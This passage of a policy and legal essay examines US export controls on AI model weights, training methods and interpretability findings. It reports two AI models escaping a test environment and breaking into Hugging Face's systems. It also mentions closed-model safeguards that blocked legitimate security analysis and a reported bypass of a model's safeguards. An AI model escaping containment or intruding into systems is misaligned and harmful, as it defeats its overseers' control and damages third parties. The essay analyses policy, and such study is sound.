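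Supporters of open weights gained an example that month, when two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face first tried to investigate with closed models, including Anthropic's Fable, but their safeguards did not distinguish analyzing an attack from carrying one out, and blocked much of the work. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. Uren's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reported that this let the company work through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) uses the incident to argue that the guardrails on closed models can themselves cause security problems.

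The incident shows that an open model can be very useful to a defender, but it does not show that defenders gain more than attackers. Uren opposes a ban on foreign open weights, but he expects open models to be capable of similar break-ins soon and points out that people can quickly remove the models' safeguards.

Much of this case rests on a comparison with open-source software, which the US government also drew in 2024. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) after an order from President Biden and 332 public comments. NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, told Axios that people had come to see open-source software as safer because "lots of people could look at it, understand it, help find bugs". The comparison is imperfect because nobody can read billions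 of weights the way a programmer reads source code, so outsiders mostly have to experiment on the model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argued in *Open-Access AI* (2024) that open weights do not by themselves ensure accountability.

The agency's conclusion was more cautious than Davidson's comparison suggests. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out in the future. It proposed judging open weights by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add to what closed models and other technologies already pose. It recommended leaving open weights unrestricted for now while the government watched for signs of greater danger.

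NTIA also explained why the government couldn't wait for harm to appear. Once an open model has a capability, it may be impossible to take that capability out of circulation. Officials therefore have to act after a closed model first shows the capability and before an open model matches it, a period NTIA called the "policymaking runway". If closed models learned to do something dangerous in January and open ones matched them in July, the government would have six months to act. So the agency kept restrictions available, including licensing before release, and mentioned existing export control law as one possible authority. It did not examine whether that law would be sufficient.

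Since then, officials in the Trump administration have been more hostile to Chinese open models than to open models in general. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office, accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of large-scale, covert distillation, or training its own model on the outputs of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations were possible. Both men objected to how Moonshot had made its model rather than to the release of its weights.

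People close to the administration disagree about openness more generally. According to CEPA's *AI Confusion*, Dean Ball drafted the administration's AI Action Plan. Ball, who now works for OpenAI, called open-weight models "inherently decelerationist", meaning that they slow AI development, but OpenAI signed the open letter anyway. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the leading closed laboratories wanted the government to "eliminate their open-source competition", according to Fierce Network's *China races ahead in open AI*.

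Universities have argued for exempting findings. In November 2024, COGR, which represents more than 220 research universities and affiliated institutions, wrote to BIS about new controls on quantum and other advanced technologies. In *Response to Interim Final Rule* (2024), COGR asks BIS to preserve the exclusion so that its members can publish "without undue administrative burden" and train a skilled workforce. It also opposes a separate deemed-export policy for quantum research, which it says would confuse an already complicated process. Universities would probably object to a separate policy for AI for the same reason.

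The Association of American Universities and four other associations told BIS that controls on foundational technologies should be "the minimum necessary" to meet a specific security concern. The Commerce Department later used its power over emerging and foundational technologies to restrict Anthropic's models.

Universities are worried partly about uncertainty. In October 2025 COGR, AAU and APLU (2025) commented on a rule that extended export restrictions to companies owned by organisations already restricted. Universities would have had to trace the ownership of foreign partners, and would have faced penalties even for honest mistakes. The associations predicted that many universities would turn down useful collaborations because they couldn't confirm who owned the partner.

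None of these comments concerns AI models. They are good evidence that universities want to keep the exclusion, but not that universities would defend publishing the weights of a model that could help someone make a weapon. The most permissive view therefore draws on two groups with different interests: universities that want to discuss and publish research freely, and companies that want to build on open models.

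### Exempt papers but license weights

One view is that the government should leave papers unrestricted but require a licence for the most capable weights, because a paper's reader still needs chips, data and engineers to use what it describes, while someone who obtains the weights already has the result of that work. BIS reasoned similarly when it created ECCN 4E091. Rozenshtein found weights the easiest target for export law, but he warned that restricting who may handle them would make it harder for American companies to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on.

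Supporters of licensing disagree about whether it should cover openly released weights. 4E091 is the main example of licensing only closed weights. A licence can protect a company's weights only if the company has not already posted them for everyone.

Anthropic supported the rule that contained this entry, but its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) introduces that support by citing competition with China and chip smuggling, so it is only weak evidence of what the company thought about licensing weights.

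Someone who wants published weights exempt could accept a control on closed weights, because it leaves publication unrestricted. But it would restrict private sharing. Under 4E091, a developer would have needed a licence to send its weights to a single safety researcher at a Brazilian university, but not to post them online for anyone to download, including foreign armed forces. Supporters of the rule can answer that few companies would give away a very expensive model just to avoid applying for a licence, but the rule did not restrict companies that wanted to give their models away for other reasons.

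Other writers would restrict open release too, because nobody can undo it. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel warned in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that without much better safety standards, each new open-weight model is "another uncontrolled experiment on the public". They want standards that developers can use to judge when release is justified, and they don't regard openness and safety as incompatible. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) similarly proposes tiers of openness, in which developers would have to demonstrate more safety before giving wider access. Its survey of the European Union, the United States, China and Britain found no commonly adopted standard for deciding when to release an advanced model openly.

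Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered the open letter in a post that Anthropic published in July 2026. He said the company had never sought a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". But he thought open models could be riskier than closed ones, because developers can't easily monitor their use or withdraw them. He wanted the government to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models before release, and to let the tests show whether a particular open model was too dangerous.

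Amodei disagreed with the signatories mainly over who benefits from wide access. He feared that in biology a capable model might help an attacker quickly turn a virus into a weapon using easily obtained materials, while producing and distributing a defence would take years even if everything went well. Giving attackers and defenders the same model would then favour the attackers. The signatories' argument is mostly about cybersecurity, where a defender who finds a flaw first can often fix it within days. Amodei and the signatories could therefore both be right about their own examples.

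A restriction on open release also has to work in practice. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* rejects the objection that only law-abiding people would obey one. Most users need a site such as Hugging Face to get the weights, or a cloud company to run them, and American law can reach both. However, NTIA noted that the French company Mistral had released one model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to shut down. It added that very large models are more likely to need commercial data centres, which makes legal orders more useful against them. Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, examined whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights.

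Licensing open release would be a larger legal change than licensing closed weights. An export licence normally approves a transfer to a known recipient in a known country, but anyone in any country can download publicly posted weights. A licence to post them would in effect be a licence to publish. To require one, BIS would have to add an exception to its exclusion for published material, like those for some encryption software and firearm files.

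One intermediate option, which NTIA considered, is to let the public use a model only through the developer's servers while giving vetted researchers access to the weights. That would preserve some outside study of the model, but somebody would have to decide which researchers qualify, and foreign researchers would presumably have the most trouble qualifying.

### Control some findings as well

A training method can be more valuable than a set of weights. Suppose a model takes 10^26 operations to train, and a researcher discovers how to train an equally good one with a quarter of that. A rival who steals the weights has one model, which newer ones will soon overtake, while a rival who learns the method and has enough chips can train the same model with 2.5 × 10^25 operations and may be able to train its successors with less compute too. If the purpose of export controls is to keep rivals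 behind, requiring a license for the weights but not for the method seems inconsistent.

This view seems to have few open advocates, at least as a rule for research meant for publication. Much of the case for it comes from people who were arguing for something else. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed regulating large AI developers instead of individual models. It gave the handling of "novel algorithmic secrets" as an example of an activity that a regulator might oversee but rules about models would miss.

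Their criticism of thresholds based on training operations also shows how much a method can matter. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. It did much better than other leading models in mathematics and programming because of this new approach, not a huge increase in training. A much smaller version, o1-mini, also outperformed many leading models in both subjects, although it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. By July 2025 nearly every other leading developer, including Google and the Chinese company DeepSeek, had adopted the approach.

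An idea spread through the industry in ten months without anyone needing OpenAI's weights. This supports the claim that findings matter, but gives less support for controlling them. If other companies worked out the method themselves after seeing what o1 could do, a licence requirement for OpenAI's research would have delayed them very little.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also considered what happens once AI systems do much of the research. A developer might use a very large model to discover a new design, then train a smaller model with that design using fewer operations than the legal threshold. A control based only on each model's training would not cover the smaller model, even though its design came from the larger one. Someone worried about rivals would want to protect the design itself.

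Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a summary of the laws the company would like to see, includes a duty for developers to secure their whole development environment, not just model weights, against external and internal threats. This duty would help prevent theft, but it would not stop a company from publishing a method. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not ask for a limit on publication either, and they do not endorse a particular set of duties.

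BIS could control a company's secret method just by adding an entry to the control list, which would mostly affect the company's foreign employees and partners. But it would have to narrow the fundamental research exclusion to control a method that researchers intend to publish. A student's conversation with a foreign colleague about an unfinished experiment might then need a licence.

BIS would also have trouble defining which methods to control. If it again based the threshold on the number of training operations, a method that reduces that number could bring a model below the threshold, so the most valuable efficiency discoveries would not be "required" for a controlled model. BIS would need to base the threshold on what a model can do. Even then, researchers often could not tell before an experiment whether its result would need a licence.

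Hazardous test results are the other candidate for control. A company can report that its model completed seven of ten tasks in a test of biological knowledge without teaching anyone how to do them. The full record of the test may contain the instructions, or the wording that bypassed the model's safeguards. The reported way around Fable's safeguards was a finding of this sort. NTIA listed "limited accessibility" to datasets about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the ways to reduce risk from open models. This came close to endorsing a limit on dangerous information, but NTIA did not propose licensing research papers.

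Capabilities can also leak through distillation, which requires only a model's answers and would remain possible under controls on both weights and findings. In Anthropic's July post, Amodei argued that distillation lets Chinese companies come within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips. The signatories of the open letter defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique, and Uren cited two specialists, including Ball, who doubted that it explained the strength of Moonshot's latest model. If Amodei is right, licensing papers would leave open a major route to American capabilities.

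### Use another instrument

Export law regulates where an item goes and who receives it. Critics of the June 2026 letter think it is poorly suited to a model that may be dangerous in anyone's hands, including an American's. Rozenshtein would prefer a statute with "meaningful standards and a defined process". A new statute could also provide a right of appeal, which would be one reason to prefer it, since the Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export decisions from the ordinary law on judicial review of agencies.

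The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, criticised the letter on practical grounds. People register for an AI service with an email address rather than a passport, and they can easily disguise their location. An American can also ask the model a question and forward the answer abroad. The institute concluded that export controls work only where there is a physical chokepoint. That claim is too broad, because the EAR have long covered technical knowledge, but the problem the institute describes is real for a service with millions of customers.

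It also raised the concern that the letter had created a tool any administration could use against a company it disliked, without publishing criteria or proving harm. It added that foreign governments now had a reason not to rely on American models.

Two days before Commerce sent the letter, Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, had set out the most detailed alternative. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which need technical approval before they can carry passengers. A qualified third party would test each model for four risks:

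- help with cyberattacks;
- help with biological weapons;
- loss of human control over the system;
- automated AI research that could make the other three worse.

The government could block or reverse a release only because of those four risks. The evaluators could be a government agency or private organisations that the government had authorised and inspected.

Amodei said he had not supported such strict rules earlier because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and a rigid law might have made companies focus on the wrong ones. Anthropic had found this with its own voluntary policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up nearly all the compliance work. He therefore backed laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices. By 2026 he thought the hacking ability of Anthropic's own models had made the danger clear enough for binding rules. He also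 thought governments might later need stricter ones if AI systems came to resemble nuclear materials more than aircraft.

The framework would leave most academic work alone. It would apply only to models that took more than 10^25 operations to train, and only if the developer earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development. A university group that adapted an open model would be far below both financial limits. Anthropic also wants large developers to publish summaries of their test results and regular reports on the risks their models pose. Requiring a company by law to publish its main conclusions is nearly the reverse of controlling hazardous findings, although the company could presumably leave out dangerous details.

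For closed models, the plan would avoid the question of whether using a hosted model is an export. For open models, it would have much the same effect as requiring a licence to publish. A regulator could order a company to switch off a model on its own servers but could not recall weights that people had already downloaded, so it would have to decide before the weights were released.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that the plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to protect its dominance. The company has a commercial interest in rules that its smaller competitors would struggle to meet, though the financial limits exempt most of them. The larger obstacle is political. According to the R Street Institute, the executive order of 2 June 2026 rules out mandatory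 licensing or advance clearance of frontier models, and the White House cut its planned voluntary review period from ninety days to thirty after industry leaders objected.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would also use a statute, but theirs would cover companies based on how much they spend on AI research or computing power, regardless of the size of each model. They estimated that five to ten American firms develop frontier systems. A regulator could then examine everything those firms do, including their security and unreleased research, without having to decide how to count the operations behind every model. The statute would be less effective against a small company that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

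Classification is an older alternative, and the 1985 directive set it as the way to restrict federally funded research. The government decides that certain information is secret and limits it to people with a clearance, which gives researchers a clear boundary. But under Executive Order 13526, which governs classification, the government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, or that others produce for it. It could classify the results of a weapons test that it ran on a company's model, but ordinarily not a training method that the company discovered with its own money.

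### Where the views conflict

The choice between these views depends on five disagreements:

- The legal status of weights is unsettled. They could be research results like the data in a paper, or a product that comes out of research, as a prototype does.
- It is unclear how much capability a finding transfers. An efficient training method could help a rival more than a finished model, while many papers on how models work may give a rival almost nothing to use.
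- Controls may not work. A rival might obtain an equally good model elsewhere, distil one or discover the method independently, and NTIA thought restrictions on weights would depend heavily on other countries' cooperation.
- The two sides count different costs. Universities and open-source developers worry about lost collaboration and outside scrutiny, while Amodei worries about a release that nobody can reverse.
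- The Constitution may forbid some of these rules. Requiring a licence to send a private file to a foreign company is different from requiring one to publish a paper or post weights for the public.

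## Whether model weights pass the legal test for research results

To claim the research exclusion for a set of weights, a developer has to show that the weights are technology or software, that they came out of fundamental research, and that it intends to publish them. The first two points are quite debatable, but in most cases the developer's publication plans determine whether the exclusion applies.

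### Technology, software or neither

Neither of the EAR's definitions fits weights well. Calling them software is difficult even for a very small model made up of a program and a file. The program multiplies one input by *a*, multiplies a second by *b* and adds the results, and the file gives *a* as 0.4 and *b* as 1.7. The program is software, but the file is a list of two numbers. The file for a large language model is the same sort of list, with billions of numbers.

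Weights can still arguably be called software, because they determine what the program does. The same program can translate French with one set of weights and write computer code with another. Some developers also pack the weights and the program into a single executable file, which as a whole is clearly software.

Calling weights technology is also awkward, because they make up most of the item that they are supposed to be information about. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) avoided this problem in 2025 by putting weights in a technology entry, 4E091. The choice looks deliberate, because BIS also barred exporters from using one of its existing licence exceptions to send "technology" specified in the entry. BIS called AI models "software programs" in the same rule, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the entry. It applied that term to the whole model and described the weights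 as numerical parameters that training adjusts, so the program could be software while the weights are information needed to use it.

BIS has removed the entry, so its 2025 classification is now only a guide to what the agency would do if it controlled weights again. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on the June 2026 letter to Anthropic, also concludes that giving someone the weights is probably a release of technology.

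A developer could argue that weights are neither technology nor software, in which case a note in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Part 734* would make secret weights as free of export controls as published ones. The text gives this argument some support, but BIS implicitly rejected it when it created 4E091, a control on model weights, and could defeat it by adding a sentence to its definitions.

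### Source code or object code

If weights are software, it matters whether they are source code or object code. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines source code as a "convenient expression" of a process, which a programming system can turn into object code, the compiled form that a machine runs.

Weights resemble object code in that an automatic process produces them and people cannot read them. Unlike object code, they are numbers that a program uses in its calculations rather than instructions that a processor executes, and they were not compiled from a version that people can read. They are more like source code in one practical respect, because developers usually change a model by training its existing weights further, much as programmers change a program by editing its source.

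The choice affects who can work with the weights inside the United States:

| If weights are | Giving a copy to a foreign colleague in the US | Sending a copy abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Deemed export | Export |
| Source code | Deemed export | Export |
| Object code | Not a deemed export | Export |
| None of these | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

Whether weights count as object code or technology matters little while they seldom need a licence, but it could matter a lot under a new control. If weights were object code, a Chinese engineer in California could copy them to her own computer without a deemed-export licence, though she could not email them to Beijing. BIS needed a special exemption for foreign employees in 4E091 only because it had classed weights as technology.

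Even if weights are technology, the rule on releases fits them awkwardly. An engineer could read through a file of weights and learn nothing, so inspecting the file may not be a release. But a deemed export also includes "otherwise transferring" technology, so giving someone a usable copy is probably a deemed export. Having permission to open the file is not, because BIS said in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (Federal Register, 2016) that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

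### Research or industrial development

The research exclusion covers software as well as technology, so weights can qualify as either. In 2015, BIS proposed limiting the exclusion to technology. Thirty-two commenters objected that researchers may write their findings "in natural-language or computer language", and BIS agreed to include software. It refused a request to exempt commodities as well, because it thought the policy behind the exclusion applied only to technology and software.

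It is less clear that training a commercial model is fundamental research. The 1985 directive contrasted fundamental research with industrial development. BIS's definition leaves out that contrast, but BIS said in the Federal Register that its shorter definition had the same scope as the directive's, so a government lawyer could argue that the contrast still applies. Much of the work on a commercial model also looks like production, which under the EAR includes product engineering, integration, testing and quality assurance. BIS's rule for weights trained abroad described them as items "produced by" a plant whose major components were chips and servers, but this is weak evidence of how BIS sees weights because it uses similar wording for other foreign products.

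An open-weight developer can reasonably answer that the directive set industrial development apart because owners ordinarily restrict the results, and this developer does not. BIS also explained that it dropped the terms "basic" and "applied" research from the definition because the core idea was that researchers would publish and share the work without restriction, and extra categories would not change the outcome. The developer's reading seems the better one, although it relies on an explanation that BIS wrote without AI models in mind.

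The research must also be of a kind whose results "ordinarily are published", so whether weights qualify depends heavily on how broadly that kind is defined. Scientists ordinarily publish machine-learning research. If the kind is limited to training the most capable language models, practice is divided, since Anthropic keeps the weights of its leading models private and Moonshot AI releases its own. It is also unclear whether the relevant results are papers or weights, which matters because many laboratories publish their papers but withhold their weights. BIS has not specified how broadly to define the kind. A very narrow definition would produce strange outcomes, because the first developer to release a new kind of model could never show that others ordinarily did so.

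### Before and after release

Once the weights are public, section 734.7 takes them outside the EAR whether or not they came from research. The research exclusion therefore matters mainly before release, or when a developer gives the weights only to some people.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March and posts the weights on 1 June. From June the weights are outside the EAR, whatever the company's purpose was. Until then, the company has to rely on section 734.8 whenever a foreign engineer copies a checkpoint (a version of the weights saved during training) or a colleague sends one to a partner in India. If the work isn't fundamental research, or the company hasn't really decided to publish, those copies are subject to the EAR even though anyone will be able to download the same file in June.

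Weights count as published only if the public is free to pass them on, so some open-weight releases may not qualify. BIS said in 2016 that copyright and ordinary property rights do not count as restrictions on this freedom. A licence that forbids using the model for weapons probably does not affect a release's status, because it restricts use rather than sharing. A licence that forbids passing the files on could disqualify a release, as could a download page where the developer approves each applicant.

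If a thief posted a company's secret weights on a public website, the weights might cease to be subject to the EAR, although the theft would still be a crime. One commenter pointed out in 2016 that the definition did not deal with material posted by someone other than its rightful owner. BIS agreed, and noted that other laws address such cases. Another commenter called internet posting a "loophole", because the site might be obscure and the definition set no minimum time for material to stay online, but BIS kept the rule as it was.

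### Five cases

These cases are hypothetical, and they assume that BIS has imposed a new licence requirement on the weights in question.

If a university group trains a model on an ordinary grant and plans to release the weights with a paper, the weights are outside the EAR from the first checkpoint, so foreign students can work on them and the group can send them to a co-author abroad. BIS presumes that university research is fundamental, but it said in 2016 that this presumption has no effect on the status of technology that fails the test. The presumption would therefore not help if a company had paid for the computing power and could veto the release. Delaying publication does not by itself change the weights' status. BIS dropped a proposed condition about delay after a commenter pointed out that publication is often late for reasons unrelated to the content. But if the group decides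 that the model is dangerous and withholds the weights, they become subject to the EAR from that point, and the foreign students already working with them might need licences to continue.

Neither exclusion covers the weights of a model that a company keeps closed. The weights are subject to the EAR from the start if the company never meant to release them, or from the day it decides not to. Storing them abroad does not count as an export if the company encrypts them end to end to a set standard, gives no third party the means of decryption and does not intentionally keep them in a country under a US arms embargo. The company can therefore keep a backup abroad, but it would have to decrypt the weights to run the model there.

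Suppose the same company gives checkpoints to a few vetted outside researchers to study how the model changed during training. The provision on unpublished manuscripts in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 734.7 Published* (2024) covers material sent "to researchers conducting fundamental research", but only if the sender intends the material to become public, which this company does not. The checkpoints are inputs to other people's research and stay subject to the EAR. If weights are technology, the company needs a licence to share them with a foreign researcher, whether that researcher is in Boston or Brazil.

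The researchers' own findings can still be exempt if the company reviews their paper only to keep its secrets out. If they train a checkpoint further and want to publish the new weights, the company will probably refuse, since the new weights would reveal most of what is in the old ones. But if the company firmly plans to release the whole series of checkpoints later, the checkpoints themselves may be research results on their way to publication, even if some researchers get early access.

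The exemption is less certain for a company that plans to post its weights but first submits the model to a voluntary thirty-day government review. If training the model was fundamental research, the weights were exempt before the review. Research under voluntary review counts as intended for publication "when" the company releases it in line with the review and any resulting controls, so the weights' status during the review depends on what "when" means. If it means "provided that", the weights stay exempt throughout. If it means "from the time that", they lose the exemption until release, and the company needs licences for foreign engineers who worked on the model freely before the review. The first reading is more sensible, because the second would penalise companies for volunteering.

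The government might then ask the company to give the model only to chosen partners for two months. If the company agrees, it accepts a restriction for national security reasons, which the definition of fundamental research does not allow, so the weights are probably subject to the EAR until the restriction ends. One could still argue that the partners' copies are exempt because the company is obeying the controls that came out of the review.

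In the last example, a company's safety team trains a small model to deceive users in one narrow way, to test methods of catching the deception. If the team releases the weights with its paper, it has about the strongest claim a company could make under section 734.8, because nobody could mistake the model for a product. Often, though, such a team would leave the weights on a server because nobody had asked for them. The weights would then be subject to the EAR because nobody intends to publish them, even if nobody has decided to keep them proprietary. The team's safety purpose makes no difference. In practice, BIS would be unlikely to restrict a model this small. A model trained with 10^21 operations would have been at one hundred-thousandth of the threshold in 4E091.

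### Whether a hosted model is already published

The Harvard Law Review essay calls section 734.7 a "plausible out" for Anthropic because the section excludes widely disseminated software. The section's examples of publication include subscriptions open to any individual, and before the June letter, anyone who accepted the company's terms could use Fable.

But unlike a journal subscriber, who receives the published articles, a Fable subscriber receives answers to their own prompts. The user never sees the weights, as the essay itself says when discussing whether access is an export. If open access were enough, every company that sells the use of a program online would have published that program, even if it kept the code secret.

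Anthropic could still use the argument as a fallback. If using Fable releases the model, as Commerce seems to have assumed, then Anthropic had already released it to everyone who signed up. Otherwise, there was no export to those users. The fallback is incomplete because published material must also be free for others to pass on, and customers can pass on Fable's answers but not the model itself. The government could therefore maintain that access is a release without conceding that it is publication, so Anthropic's better defence is that no release took place. BIS's 2016 explanation supports that defence in its remarks on potential access and its statement that the EAR, with limited exceptions, do not control services as such.

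According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply that rivals can distil a hosted model, so access amounts to release. The essay's answer is an analogy to object code. Giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export, even though people can slowly and imperfectly work back from it to something like the source code. The analogy is good for users inside the country but weaker for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export.

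### Weights as findings or as a product

The best argument for treating weights as findings is that the learned numbers in much smaller models are plainly research results. A medical paper might report that a patient's risk score equals 0.3 times one measurement plus 0.5 times another. A computer learned those two numbers from data, much as it learns a language model's weights, and other scientists need them to check the paper's claims and build on them. A language model has billions more such numbers, but it is hard to say at what size they would stop being a finding. Section 734.7 also supports this argument, because its list of what an author may submit for publication includes datasets, algorithms and "some other representation of knowledge".

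The counterargument is that people want the risk score's two numbers partly to learn about the disease, but they want a language model's weights almost entirely for what the model can do. Someone can run the model without understanding anything about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security already draws this distinction for encryption software. In a note on the control list, it states that it controls such software for its "functional capacity" and not for any informational value, and treats it like a commodity for licensing.

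BIS included software in the research exclusion without asking whether anyone would learn from it, even though most software is useful for what it does. That weights are also useful for what they do is therefore more a reason to change the rule than a way of reading it. BIS wrote an exception for encryption but has not written one for weights. Under the current text, weights that a developer is free to publish and intends to publish have a good claim to the exclusion. The main doubt is whether a commercial training run counts as research.

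A clearer rule would have to come from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as a general statement. A developer can ask BIS for a classification or an advisory opinion on its own model, but under BIS rules it may not rely on the answer as a ruling on whether the model is subject to the Export Administration Regulations. BIS would need to classify weights as technology, software or a separate category, and decide whether letting foreign employees handle them is a deemed export. It would also have to decide whether a company that trains a model for open release is doing fundamental research. For weights, it could drop that question and consider only whether the company plans to publish. It would then need a way to check the plan. A dated public commitment would be easy to verify and would address the risk that a company invents an unrecorded intention afterwards.

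BIS would also have to cover limited access for vetted researchers and for partners who receive a model during a government review. A provision for cancelled releases would be the hardest to write. Under the present text, a laboratory that withholds a dangerous model takes on export obligations it could have avoided by posting the weights publicly.

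## Whether interpretability findings can stay exempt

An interpretability study produces several things, and a company can publish some and hold back the rest, whereas weights are one set of files that a developer either releases or keeps. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) lists these products as findings about how a model handles its inputs, explanations of its internal mechanisms, and methods for studying its behaviour. Researchers share them as papers, code and tools trained on a model's internal activity.

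### What a study reveals

Papers and code on a public website are outside the EAR, like other published material. So are trained tools that anyone can download and pass on, although these look more like models than papers. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released tools called sparse autoencoders for seven of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each layer of a language model outputs a long list of numbers that mean little to a human reader. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the list as a mix of a few "features" from a large dictionary. Some features match recognisable things, such as Chinese text.

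For the Qwen3.5 model with 27 billion weights, each list has 5,120 numbers and the dictionary has about 80,000 features, of which the tool uses 50 or 100 at a time. The model has 64 layers and each needs its own dictionary, so a full set contains more than 50 billion numbers, about twice as many as the model. If a company kept such a tool secret, lawyers would have the same trouble classifying it as they have with weights.

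Studies of closed models reveal something about weights that nobody outside the company can see. Anthropic has described a "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts not shown in its output, and a method for translating Claude's internal activity into readable text. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) mention in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that many of the connections they had calculated between features in Claude 3.5 Haiku went unused across millions of tokens. A competitor learns a general fact from this, but not the value of any weight.

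A dictionary of Claude's features would reveal more, because it would record how the model represents particular concepts, but someone without the weights would have no internal activity to apply it to. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) announced an improved "lens" for reading concepts from a model's middle layers in *Circuits Updates*. They released the code and some trained lenses, with a public demonstration on an open Qwen model.

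### Whether understanding a model helps build a stronger one

The main argument for restricting these findings is that engineers can use them to improve models. The standard example is the induction head, a mechanism that Anthropic researchers studied in 2022. It finds an earlier appearance of the current word and predicts the word that followed it. If a story has mentioned "Ada Okafor" once, an induction head helps the model write "Okafor" after the next "Ada".

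Later that year, Fu and colleagues used this idea to design H3, a new kind of layer, in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). Most language models rely on attention, which compares each word with the others, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. State space models instead carry a running summary forward, so doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the work. But they were worse at language than attention models, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

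"Hungry Hungry Hippos" gave small two-layer models a string of symbols in which one special symbol appeared twice, and asked for the symbol that had followed it the first time. Guessing would score 5 per cent, a model with attention scored 100, and two earlier state space designs scored 35.6 and 6.8. The paper's new design, H3, added a memory for recent symbols and a multiplication step for comparing them, and it also scored 100. Understanding what the earlier designs lacked also led to better results on a real language benchmark.

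A LessWrong post, *Interpretability externalities case study*, presented H3 as the first real example of a worry that had been mostly theoretical. One reply was that researchers had credited interpretability for earlier advances, but none of those had contributed to the best models or lasted as models grew. That reply is now weaker in at least one respect, because Mamba, a later design that builds on H3, supplies many of the layers in some large commercial models, including Nvidia's Nemotron series. It is hard to say how much of this is due to the work on induction heads, because engineers were already using a similar memory test.

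The cases from 2026 are more direct, because the researchers used a model's own features to train it. Deng and colleagues first worked on a fault that makes Qwen models switch languages mid-answer. They found that the feature for Chinese became more active just before a switch to Chinese, so they penalised excess activity in that feature during training. In the smallest model, the share of answers that wrongly switched to Chinese fell from 0.81 to 0.22 per cent. In a larger model, it fell only from 0.96 to 0.66 per cent. The larger model's score on a general knowledge test also dropped by two points in a related run, though its programming score rose.

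They also used features to choose training data. They looked for safety-related features that the existing examples rarely activated, then generated 4,000 new examples to fill the gaps. Trained on these and 4,000 real examples, the model correctly classed prompts as safe or refused them 77.75 per cent of the time, against 71.75 per cent with 8,000 real examples. With 120,000 real examples, it reached 78.75 per cent.

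Their attempt to improve reasoning directly was less successful. Amplifying features did not produce correct answers to problems that needed several exact steps, and it risked making the text less fluent. Deng and colleagues instead used features to make the model repeat itself endlessly in one of each group of practice answers, so that it could learn not to. Repetition fell much further than with ordinary training. The largest model's score on a multilingual mathematics test rose from 76.56 to 82.40 per cent, compared with 77.64 after ordinary training, but some other scores fell.

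In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire trained Google's open model Gemma-3-12B-IT to correct its false statements. They first built small classifiers, called probes, to predict from the model's internal activity whether a claim was false and whether a correction had fixed it. They then rewarded the model for corrections that the probes classified as successful. Using probes cost about one-ninetieth as much per correction as having a stronger model check the facts online.

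The complete system made 58 per cent fewer false statements, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the model becoming more truthful by default. The other 48 came from monitoring the model as it wrote and having it correct doubtful claims, with the system choosing the best of 32 attempts, so most of the gain depended on keeping the monitoring running.

Christopher Potts of Stanford argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that such examples understate the influence of interpretability. He counts the long informal study of attention as interpretability, including work on why models give some words far more weight than they seem to deserve, and says it led to many fundamental improvements. By that definition, much ordinary machine-learning research is interpretability, and a rule restricting interpretability would cover a large part of the field.

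Orgad and colleagues give reasons to expect less. They cite a 2024 study by Mosbach and colleagues, which found that most citations of interpretability papers do not credit them with any change to training, model design or evaluation. They also cite a benchmark on which ordinary prompting and further training often controlled models better than interpretability methods did. But they mention robotics researchers who used an interpretability method to find harmful training examples and matched or beat the best previous results with a third of the data.

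Companies see commercial value in interpretability research. Alibaba Cloud says that interpretability could become one of the "core engines" of model improvement, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire. These examples show what the companies hope for but don't establish what the methods have achieved.

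Interpretability can improve training, but the measured gains so far are mostly repairs to particular faults in fairly small models, and they are much smaller than the gains from teaching models to reason at length. The repairs are also hard to separate from safety work. For example, a rule against exporting methods that improve a model would restrict a method for reducing false statements, which is a goal of safety research.

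### The argument over publication

In a 2023 post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, AI safety researchers Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote that the answer depends on the project. They thought researchers should publish most work widely, but should first show a few trusted people any findings that could greatly strengthen models.

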